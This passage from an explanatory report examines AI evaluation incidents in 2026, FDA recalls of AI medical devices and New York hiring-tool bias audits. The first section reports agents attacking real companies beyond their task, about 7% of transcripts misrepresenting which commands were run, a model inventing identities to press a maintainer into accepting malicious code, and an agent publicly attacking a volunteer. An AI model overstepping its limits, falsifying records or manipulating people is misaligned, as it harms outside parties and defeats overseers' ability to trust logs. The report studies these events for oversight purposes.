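OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway.

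Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's own report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

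OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company to get around a safeguard that did not exist, and hiding the answers better would not have removed their motive for the attack. An agent could have passed by submitting a forged flag, so a high score on this test did not necessarily reflect hacking skill.

The investigators also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, which are records any auditor would rely on, agents had made it look as though they ran one command when they had actually run another. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate such records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators.

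OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that they identify every removal that was important to their conclusions. Their agreement covered seven questions and left out the earlier incidents in training, the quality of the safeguards and the planned remedies. Evaluators working inside the company all year might have seen the warnings in May, but this team arrived later, and the account of those warnings comes only from OpenAI.

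The investigators took no payment except about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also disclose that they worded and redacted some parts differently because they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

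### Irregular's open connection

Irregular builds simulated networks in which developers can test how well their models hack. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet during Irregular's tests and compromised outside organisations. The developers blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular replied that this was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that the company had no open issues. Irregular also plans to publish a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

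Irregular's description fits Anthropic's published account of its own cases. The internet connection was already open, so the agents there did not break through a barrier. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and accepts that either side could have discovered it by checking the connection before the tests or reading the logs more carefully.

Three developers had incidents in environments from the same supplier, so counting these as three independent failures would be misleading. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's cases as a problem in the evaluation supply chain. Even an outside evaluator that is independent of every developer it serves can expose them all to the same mistake.

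### Anthropic's search through 141,006 runs

Two days after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have had internet access. Six of these runs, all in Irregular's environment, led to break-ins at real organisations and made up three incidents. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

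In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, it then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
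| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Took the internet for a replica, then realised that the target was real and stopped |

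Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate may be low because the model seldom had both internet access and a reason to look for another target. The total includes every run in which internet access was possible. Anthropic does not state how many runs actually had access, or how many of those gave the model such a reason. When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

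In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so it seemed reasonable that they mistook real systems for parts of the simulation. Anthropic has since withdrawn that interpretation because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

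Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence in the transcripts and restarted the models from various points. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. Only unambiguous evidence stopped it. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the real incident, which Anthropic at first found encouraging, but it continued in most of the reruns. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and pursued their tasks recklessly.

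Anthropic's tests before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe, though they had revealed milder forms. In a business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices although it had earlier called the practice unethical. But Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. METR had also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The industry knew that agents could behave in broadly this way, but its tests did not include the situations in which the behaviour became serious.

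### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters. The agents ran on isolated machines to protect the institute's own systems, and none tried to break out. People on the internet had no comparable protection, and the agents' instructions did not forbid approaching them.

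UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

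Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, out of 43 runs of that model (21%), and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere. One agent was responsible for most of the activity, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and used accounts and instructions it had left on a public website.

On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and shut everything down within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the test itself. All of this happened after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident. UK AISI admits it did not reconsider internet access quickly enough as models improved.

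### Should this harm count against testing?

Any estimate of how many incidents tests prevent should subtract the incidents they cause. Suppose 100 suppliers of agents like the shop's refund agent each commission one attack test a year, and the tests prevent four incidents a year in total. If one test in fifty escapes its test environment and harms someone, the tests also cause two incidents a year, so the net reduction is two rather than four. Developers and their customers gain most from a test, but the harm can fall on others, such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in one.

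Much of the harm in 2026 arose from conditions that are unusual outside tests. The agents had orders to hack, their filters were off, and some of their tasks had no solution. OpenAI also let some agents work on a problem far longer than its products allow. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic calculates that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three main incidents in its study. Both companies are assessing their own products, but if they are even roughly right, most customers would never have seen behaviour this severe.

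But the underlying tendency also appeared outside hacking tests. The agent that attacked the package service on 8 May was trying to complete a spreadsheet. Another agent in training had to give a social media post a particular time, found no button for it, and took full control of its machine to change the time. A customer's refund agent could face an equally impossible task, such as refunding an order that no longer exists in the system. At least one case has also occurred in public use. Anthropic recounts in its research on agent misconduct that after a volunteer for the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to make them reconsider.

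This supports the view that the tests exposed something developers needed to know, though the timing supports it less well. The tests were part of Anthropic's checks before release, but Anthropic did not learn until August what an early version of Opus 4.6 had done in January. By then it was already calling Opus 4.6 an older model. Developers get no warning from a test if nobody reads the results. OpenAI's announcement prompted the search, and that announcement followed Hugging Face's discovery of the break-in. If Hugging Face had not noticed it, the cases at Irregular might have stayed unknown for much longer.

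Developers could have learned these things without anyone being harmed. Anthropic has since reproduced the behaviour in a sealed simulation, where the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. However, sealed tests can show less when models recognise that they are being tested, and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Realistic tests are more informative, which is why UK AISI had allowed internet access.

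Any account of what testing achieves should therefore include the harm, but most of it came from weak containment and unread logs. Testers can strengthen containment and read the logs without giving up the tests, though it is still uncertain how much realism the tests would lose.

### Repairs to the tests themselves

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, stopped all use of the internal model and began to rebuild its research environment. It is restricting internet access, putting risky agents in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls, and extending the automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and tests. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule addresses the failure on 27 June more directly than any of the new barriers. OpenAI also plans to have its own models attack the environment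 regularly, which is sensible because its previous repair lasted less than two days.

Anthropic has set requirements that outside evaluators must meet before they run unreleased models without filters. It has also added new tests, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it, too, accepted the agent's insistence that it was in a simulation. A developer relying on this kind of monitor could have checked the transcript and still missed the attack.

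UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding live monitoring and a check that each task has a permitted solution, and it is searching past tests for similar behaviour. It also plans an outside review by METR, but the two organisations were still discussing the scope when UK AISI published its report.

Anthropic has already signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, on broader terms than OpenAI set. The investigation will initially run for eight weeks. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it.

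## AI medical devices: testing before clearance and recalls after it

By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 78% of them in radiology, according to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Because some of these devices went through a clinical study before authorisation and recalls are public, researchers can compare the later records of tested and untested devices, which nobody has yet done for AI agents. Two teams have made this comparison, and both found more recalls among devices without a reported study, but much of the difference may have other causes.

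### Clearance by resemblance to an older device

The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (such as bandages), class II (such as MRI scanners) and class III (such as pacemakers). A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires clinical trials. Most manufacturers of lower-risk devices use the 510(k) route instead. *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, 2023) explains that the manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the *predicate*. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness.

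A company whose software flags possible strokes on brain scans can get FDA clearance through the 510(k) route without testing it on new patients. It can name an older stroke-flagging product as the predicate and show how its own software performs on stored scans. A traditional 510(k) review takes the FDA 82 days on average, compared with 181 for premarket approval. The 510(k) route accounted for 97% of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*).

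A new device can inherit the faults of its predicate. Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, examined 35,176 devices of all kinds. Manufacturers later recalled 11.4% of them. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 9 percentage points more likely to be recalled. The study shows only an association, which may arise because some product types are prone to recalls.

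A company that modifies its own device can get an even faster review by filing a "special" 510(k), which the FDA aims to decide within 30 days. In *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data*, Maisel (2011) found that special 510(k)s made up 34% of the clearances that later had a recall and 22% of those that did not. An update also introduced Waymo's school-bus fault.

### What a recall is

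A recall is an action to deal with a device that is defective or may endanger health. It can correct the device instead of removing it from the market, according to RAPS (2023), a professional society for regulatory staff. In a class I recall, there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause death or serious harm. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and class III covers problems unlikely to hurt anyone. Device classes are numbered in the opposite direction, with class I the least risky.

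Most recalls are not class I, the most serious kind. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) reports that 17 of 160 devices in an FDA programme for promising new technology had a class I or class II recall by mid-2025, and only one of these was class I. Maisel notes that companies sometimes issue a recall when the chance of a malfunction or injury is below 1%. A recall is therefore different from an incident, since it can come before anyone has been hurt, and a device can hurt people without ever being recalled.

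### More recalls where no study was reported

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these.

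Of the 182 recall events, 43.4% happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general, according to Lee and colleagues. This is partly because most AI devices are new, and one cleared in 2023 cannot yet have been recalled in its fourth year. After allowing for this, an estimated 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall within a year of clearance, compared with 1.6% of all 510(k) devices in Maisel's data from 2003 to 2009. Within five years, the figures were 8.2% and 7.4%. AI devices therefore seem to be recalled sooner but not much more often, although the two sets of figures come from different periods.

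Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall as devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Even the lower end of that interval is a sizeable difference. If companies recalled 4 in every 100 devices with reported validation, an odds ratio of 2.8 would imply recalls of about 10 in every 100 otherwise similar devices without it.

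*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. It separates summaries that reported that no clinical study was done from those that didn't mention whether one was, and estimates recall risk with a model that adjusts for many other features.

| Clinical study, according to the FDA summary | Devices | Recalled | Modelled one-year risk (95% interval) |
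|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.69% (1.15% to 12.67%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.91% (1.63% to 16.81%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.40% (1.62% to 19.16%) |

The modelled risks are for a typical radiology device that combines hardware and software and has no reported problems, so they can't be compared directly with the raw percentages. The ratios between rows can be. Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one in the raw counts, and about 1.3 times the risk in the model.

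For devices whose summaries did not say whether a study was done, the model gives a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning they were 39% more likely to have a recall at any given time. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the result is compatible with no effect or even a slightly lower risk. Ren and colleagues still count it as evidence of increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. With more than 30 candidate factors in the model, a threshold that low can easily produce a false positive.

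If the clinical studies alone explained the raw gap, requiring one for each of the 218 devices would have prevented about 11 of their 17 recalls. If they alone explained the adjusted gap, it would have prevented about 4. The two papers don't independently confirm each other, since both teams took their devices from the same FDA list within a few months.

### Why the gap shrinks

Whether a device includes hardware is the strongest known predictor of a recall. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner with AI inside can fail in ways that software can't, such as overheating, leaking or losing power.

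Even if clinical studies had no effect, a difference in hardware alone could produce the exact recall rates in the table. This would happen if 57% of the devices without a study contained hardware, for a recall rate of 7.8%, and only 5% of the devices with a study did, for a rate of 2.6%. The real groups probably differed less, but hardware could still explain part of the gap.

Recall rates also differed by reporting duties and type of company. The FDA lets some manufacturers report certain malfunctions in grouped summaries instead of one by one. Devices eligible for this arrangement had a recall rate of 6.7%, compared with 1.7% for the rest. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. After adjustment, their odds of a recall were 5.9 times those of private companies.

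Company type and hardware are both strong predictors, but each team adjusted for only one of the two. Lee and colleagues left out hardware, so their estimate of 2.8 may be too high. Ren and colleagues left out company type, which could have biased their estimate in either direction.

Ren and colleagues' estimate may also be too low, because their model adjusts for problems that people reported after clearance. If a manufacturer skips the clinical study, hospital staff might misread the software's output in a way the study would have revealed, and their complaints might lead to a recall. The missing study would then have caused the recall through those complaints, so comparing the device only with others that drew the same complaints would remove much of the study's effect. The team also used a statistical method that pulls weak effects towards zero, to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern.

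An analysis that adjusted for hardware and company type, but not for later complaints, would be more informative than either published model. The current evidence doesn't show whether clinical studies prevent a substantial share of recalls or hardly any.

### What counted as a clinical study

Windecker and colleagues, who compiled the device data that Ren and colleagues used, found that 259 of the 505 summaries reporting a clinical study did not give its design. Another 193 studies were retrospective, which usually means running the software on existing records. Of the rest, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised trials. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to read the summaries of 1,227 devices and found that the share describing prospective testing had stayed at around 10% from 1995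 to 2025.

Lee and colleagues' data give little sign that more demanding clinical studies prevent more recalls, as they presumably would if clinical testing prevents recalls. Recalled devices averaged 2.0 recalls each with prospective validation, 1.9 with retrospective validation, and 3.4 with neither. But with only 60 recalled devices across the three groups, a real difference between the two kinds of study could easily have gone unnoticed.

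As far as the public record shows, most of these tests were not third-party audits. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and industry had sponsored 32 of those 34. The recall studies therefore mostly compare manufacturers that tested their devices on clinical data with manufacturers that did not report doing so. They provide evidence on the value of pre-deployment testing, but little on whether an outside examiner adds to it.

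Both studies also include only devices that reached the market, which makes testing look less useful than it is. If a company abandons a device because its clinical study went badly, that study may have prevented a great deal of harm, but the device appears in neither dataset.

### Recalls depend on somebody noticing

A company can recall a device only after it learns of a fault. It will learn much sooner that its software misses one tumour in fifty if 2,000 hospitals use the software than if 20 do. Neither team could account for this by dividing recalls by the number of patients or scans. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors for faster launches may explain the high recall rate at listed companies, but larger sales and bigger compliance departments would produce the same pattern.

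Lee and colleagues also excluded software updates that the manufacturer had not labelled as recalls, so some repairs were not counted. A company that fixed a faulty program through a routine update would therefore look as safe as one whose program never had the fault. Software faults are easier to fix without a recall than a cracked scanner housing, which may partly explain why software-only devices have so few recalls.

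Reports of harm are not a reliable substitute. Li and colleagues had an AI model reclassify 1,841 reports about AI devices, and it disagreed with the manufacturer about the type of event in 119. Four human reviewers then checked the six disagreements that involved deaths. They agreed unanimously that one manufacturer had filed a stroke patient's death during an MRI scan as an injury. They also agreed that three other cases labelled as deaths should have been labelled as malfunctions. Because the errors run in both directions, a simple count of deaths would be wrong even if every death were reported.

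### More testing, more recalls

A low recall rate does not prove good testing. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared recalls for 28,556 devices of all kinds. Devices that had gone through premarket approval, which includes clinical trials, had 2.7 times the hazard of recall of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. The gap reflects selection bias rather than harm from the trials, because the FDA requires trials for the devices most likely to hurt someone.

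Comparing high-risk devices with one another removes some of this bias. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) compared 193 devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023, of which 35.2% later had a serious recall. According to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026), the researchers found no consistent link between these recalls and the strength of the evidence before approval.

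One comparison did favour better trials. Class I recalls, the most serious kind, affected 33.3% of devices whose main study had a single group of patients and no controls, but 6.3% of those whose study ran a control group alongside ($p = 0.03$). This result needs confirmation, because only 20 devices had a class I recall and many other features tested showed no difference.

Trials may miss so much because they are short and some are small. Manufacturers traced 71.7% of the recalls to causes that were present before approval, most often the design. But the main studies had followed patients for a median of six to nine months, and the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. Of the 34 registered trials of AI devices, nine enrolled fewer than 100 people. By the rule of three, a trial that small cannot rule out a failure rate of 3%, even if it records no failures.

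### Third-party review of 510(k) applications

One FDA programme looks much closer to a third-party audit. Under a 1997 law, manufacturers of eligible devices can send a 510(k) application to an accredited outside organisation instead of directly to the FDA. The organisation reviews the application and recommends a decision, and the FDA makes the final one. Class III devices, devices without a predicate, permanent implants and life-sustaining devices are not eligible.

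Ren and colleagues report that manufacturers recalled 5.5% of the AI devices eligible for this programme and 4.1% of the ineligible ones. After adjustment, however, the ineligible devices had 1.67 times the hazard of recall (interval 0.86 to 5.05). Neither comparison is evidence about third-party review, because eligibility means only that a manufacturer could have chosen such a review. Miller and colleagues report that the programme's share of 510(k) reviews peaked at 9.3% in 2008 and was 2.4% in 2020, so the FDA itself presumably reviewed most of the eligible AI devices.

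A search found only one study, Maisel's, that compares recalls after actual third-party review with recalls after FDA review. He studied devices of all kinds from 2003 to 2009. Third parties had reviewed 9.9% of the 510(k) clearances that later had a recall and 7.3% of those that did not, so the odds of recall were about 1.4 times as high after third-party review as after FDA review.

This is the opposite of what one would hope, especially as the riskiest devices were not eligible. But Maisel did not adjust for the type of device, and some types have far more recalls than others. Radiology devices, for example, made up 17.8% of the clearances with a recall and 10.1% of those without. If manufacturers of recall-prone types chose outside review more often, the organisations could have done good work and still have a worse record. The figures do not support the idea that third-party review reduces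 recalls, but they are too crude to show that it increases them.

Other evidence also casts doubt on the quality of some reviews. FDA staff often had to go back to the manufacturer and repeat work that the outside organisation should have done, and Miller and colleagues report that this became more common during the pandemic. In August 2021 the FDA withdrew the accreditation of one organisation, Accelerated Device Approval Services, for misrepresenting the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer. Even a careful and honest reviewer in this programme mainly examines the manufacturer's documents. If the manufacturer tested its stroke software on unrepresentative scans, the reviewer may notice that the sample looks odd, but won't see how the software performs in an ordinary emergency department.

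### The Epic sepsis model

Independent researchers can measure a product's performance directly by running it on a hospital's own patients. The best-known example is a 2021 test of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, had developed the model, and more than half of US hospitals were using it. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

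If 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would raise 180 alerts at those rates. Of these, 23 would be correct, and the model would miss the other 47 cases. Staff would get about seven false alarms for every case the model caught, which would give them a good reason to ignore its alerts.

The outside validation found a serious weakness in a product already in wide use. It does not show how many patients were harmed, because doctors may have recognised many of the missed cases on their own. It also cannot show whether patients benefited from the discovery, which would depend on what Epic and the hospitals changed afterwards.

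To measure the effect on patients directly, researchers need a trial in which some wards or hospitals use the device and others do not, with deaths or complications as the outcome. Such trials are possible for AI devices, but Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only three of 1,357 devices had a registered trial with patients' health as the main outcome.

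## Bias audits: face-analysis products and New York's hiring law

A bias audit tests whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. After an audit, a company may publish the results, its product may score better when retested, and people may suffer less discrimination. Each of these can happen without the others. Researchers have measured the change in test scores for face-analysis software. For hiring software in New York City, where a law requires audits, they have mostly counted how many employers published one. They have not measured whether discrimination fell in either case.

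### An audit nobody commissioned

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. Their test photographs, called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, show members of parliament from African and European countries, which gave them many dark-skinned and many light-skinned faces. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++, and published the error rates under the companies' names. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

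The three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same photographs and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

| | All photographs | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in error rate at the three named companies | 5.72 to 8.3 points | 17.7 to 30.4 points |
| Amazon's error rate in the follow-up | 8.66% | 31.37% |
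| Kairos's error rate in the follow-up | 6.60% | 22.50% |

Amazon and Kairos are a useful comparison group, but their error rates at the time of the first audit are unknown. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had also fallen by 17.7 points, the smallest fall at any of the named companies, it would have started at 49%, about the same as random guessing. Amazon therefore probably improved by less, which suggests that public naming had an effect beyond the industry's general progress. The same calculation for Kairos gives a starting rate of 40%, which is poor but possible, so Kairos provides weaker evidence. With only five companies, other differences between them could also explain the gap.

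The audit seems to have done less to improve products it did not name. Amazon and Kairos had access to its 2018 finding that their competitors' software failed on darker-skinned women, but their own software still had this problem when Raji and Buolamwini tested it.

It is harder to tell whether the named products improved in general or only on the published test. Training the software on many more dark-skinned faces would probably have improved it for everyone, but a company could have scored just as well by tuning it to portraits of politicians, and it might still fail on a teenager's phone picture taken in poor light. Repeating the test on the same photographs can't distinguish between the two. Photographs the companies had never seen would have been more informative. The replay of old attacks on Gemini 3 Pro had a similar weakness.

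Even a general improvement would mean only that the software misclassified fewer faces. Whether that prevented any harm depends on how customers used the software, which the test did not cover.

These results describe software from 2018 and are too old to use for judging a current product. But after the companies changed their products, outsiders tested them again and published the results, a step missing from most of the other cases so far.

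### What New York's law requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It covers *automated employment decision tools*, such as software that scores job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the result beyond the fee. Penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

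The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of this group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most selected group that the tool selects}}.$$

Suppose the online shop uses a tool to decide which applicants for a warehouse job get an interview. The tool selects 80 of 200 white applicants (40%) and 30 of 100 Black applicants (30%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb US regulators have long used, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. If the tool had selected two more Black applicants, the ratio would have been 0.8, which meets the rule. When groups are small, chance alone can therefore determine whether an employer meets the rule.

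Some tools give every applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure cannot reliably detect bias. They work for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1, so the published audit would show no difference between the groups. But if the men's scores are more spread out than the women's, the top 20 applicants might be 18 men and 2 women. An employer that interviews only those 20 would select women at one ninth the rate of men.

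The law does not require a tool to reach 0.8 or any other ratio. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under the city's guidance, employers need not act on the audit's result either. The law therefore requires a check for one kind of fault but leaves any fix to the employer. Its designers expected job seekers to avoid employers with unfair tools and thereby push employers and vendors towards fairer ones.

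### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how many employers complied in the law's first months. For the study, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

It would be easy to conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law, but these figures can't support that. An employer that uses no automated tool needs no audit. One that uses a tool may still fall outside the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only in the following cases:

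- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The output counts for more than any other criterion.
- The output can overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

The shop needs an audit if it gives the tool's score a weight of 60% and the interview 40%, but not if it reverses the weights and never lets the score overrule anyone, even though the same software may reject the same people. Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. An employer may also have sent its notices by email or put its audit on a page that the students did not find. Wright and colleagues call it *null compliance* when the public can't tell whether an employer broke the law.

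The denominator, the number of employers that used tools the law covers, is again missing. If 25 of the 391 employers used such tools, the 18 published audits would mean that 72% complied, but if 200 did, only 9% complied.

Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. A low impact ratio could help somebody sue them for discrimination, which can cost much more than the city's fines. One possible explanation Wright and colleagues give for a missing audit is that the employer had one done and kept it private to avoid this risk. If employers with bad results do this more often, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. This selection bias gets worse as the penalty for a bad result rises relative to the penalty for not publishing.

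### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for audits from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and, where the report specified it, one type of job. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers or auditors also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

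In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Earlier work by Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The results may differ largely because the first figure is a share of audits and the second is a share of individual ratios. If an audit reported 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, it would have a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that nearly all its ratios pass, even if most audits contain at least one that fails.

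All the low ratios appeared when auditors separated applicants by race, or by race and sex together. None came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected or favourably scored a group of non-white applicants at less than four fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

#### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

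The low ratios may not be the worst of it, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range in which each group's true selection rate $r$ could lie. If the tool selected $s$ of $n$ known members of a group, and $x$ applicants are of unknown background, then

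$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le r \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

Suppose the shop's tool selected 40% of white applicants and 36 of 100 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If they were all Black and the tool rejected them all, it selected 24% of Black applicants and the true ratio is 0.6. If they were all Black and it selected them all, the true ratio is 1.43.

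On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8. Many audits with a reassuring ratio therefore cannot rule out bias, although these calculations don't show that the tools are biased.

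#### Whose applicants the auditor examined

An employer's audit may include few or none of its own applicants. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and the law firm Littler notes that the audit need not be specific to a job. If one employer interviews everyone who scores above 50 and another requires 90, the pooled ratio may describe neither. Gerchick and colleagues found reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by employers including JetBlue and Pfizer, that seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses. Readers who counted these as separate tests would overestimate the amount of evidence.

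About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In some cases the auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to give every group an impact ratio near 1, however the tool treats real people, so such an audit cannot detect bias in the tool.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision it contributes to.

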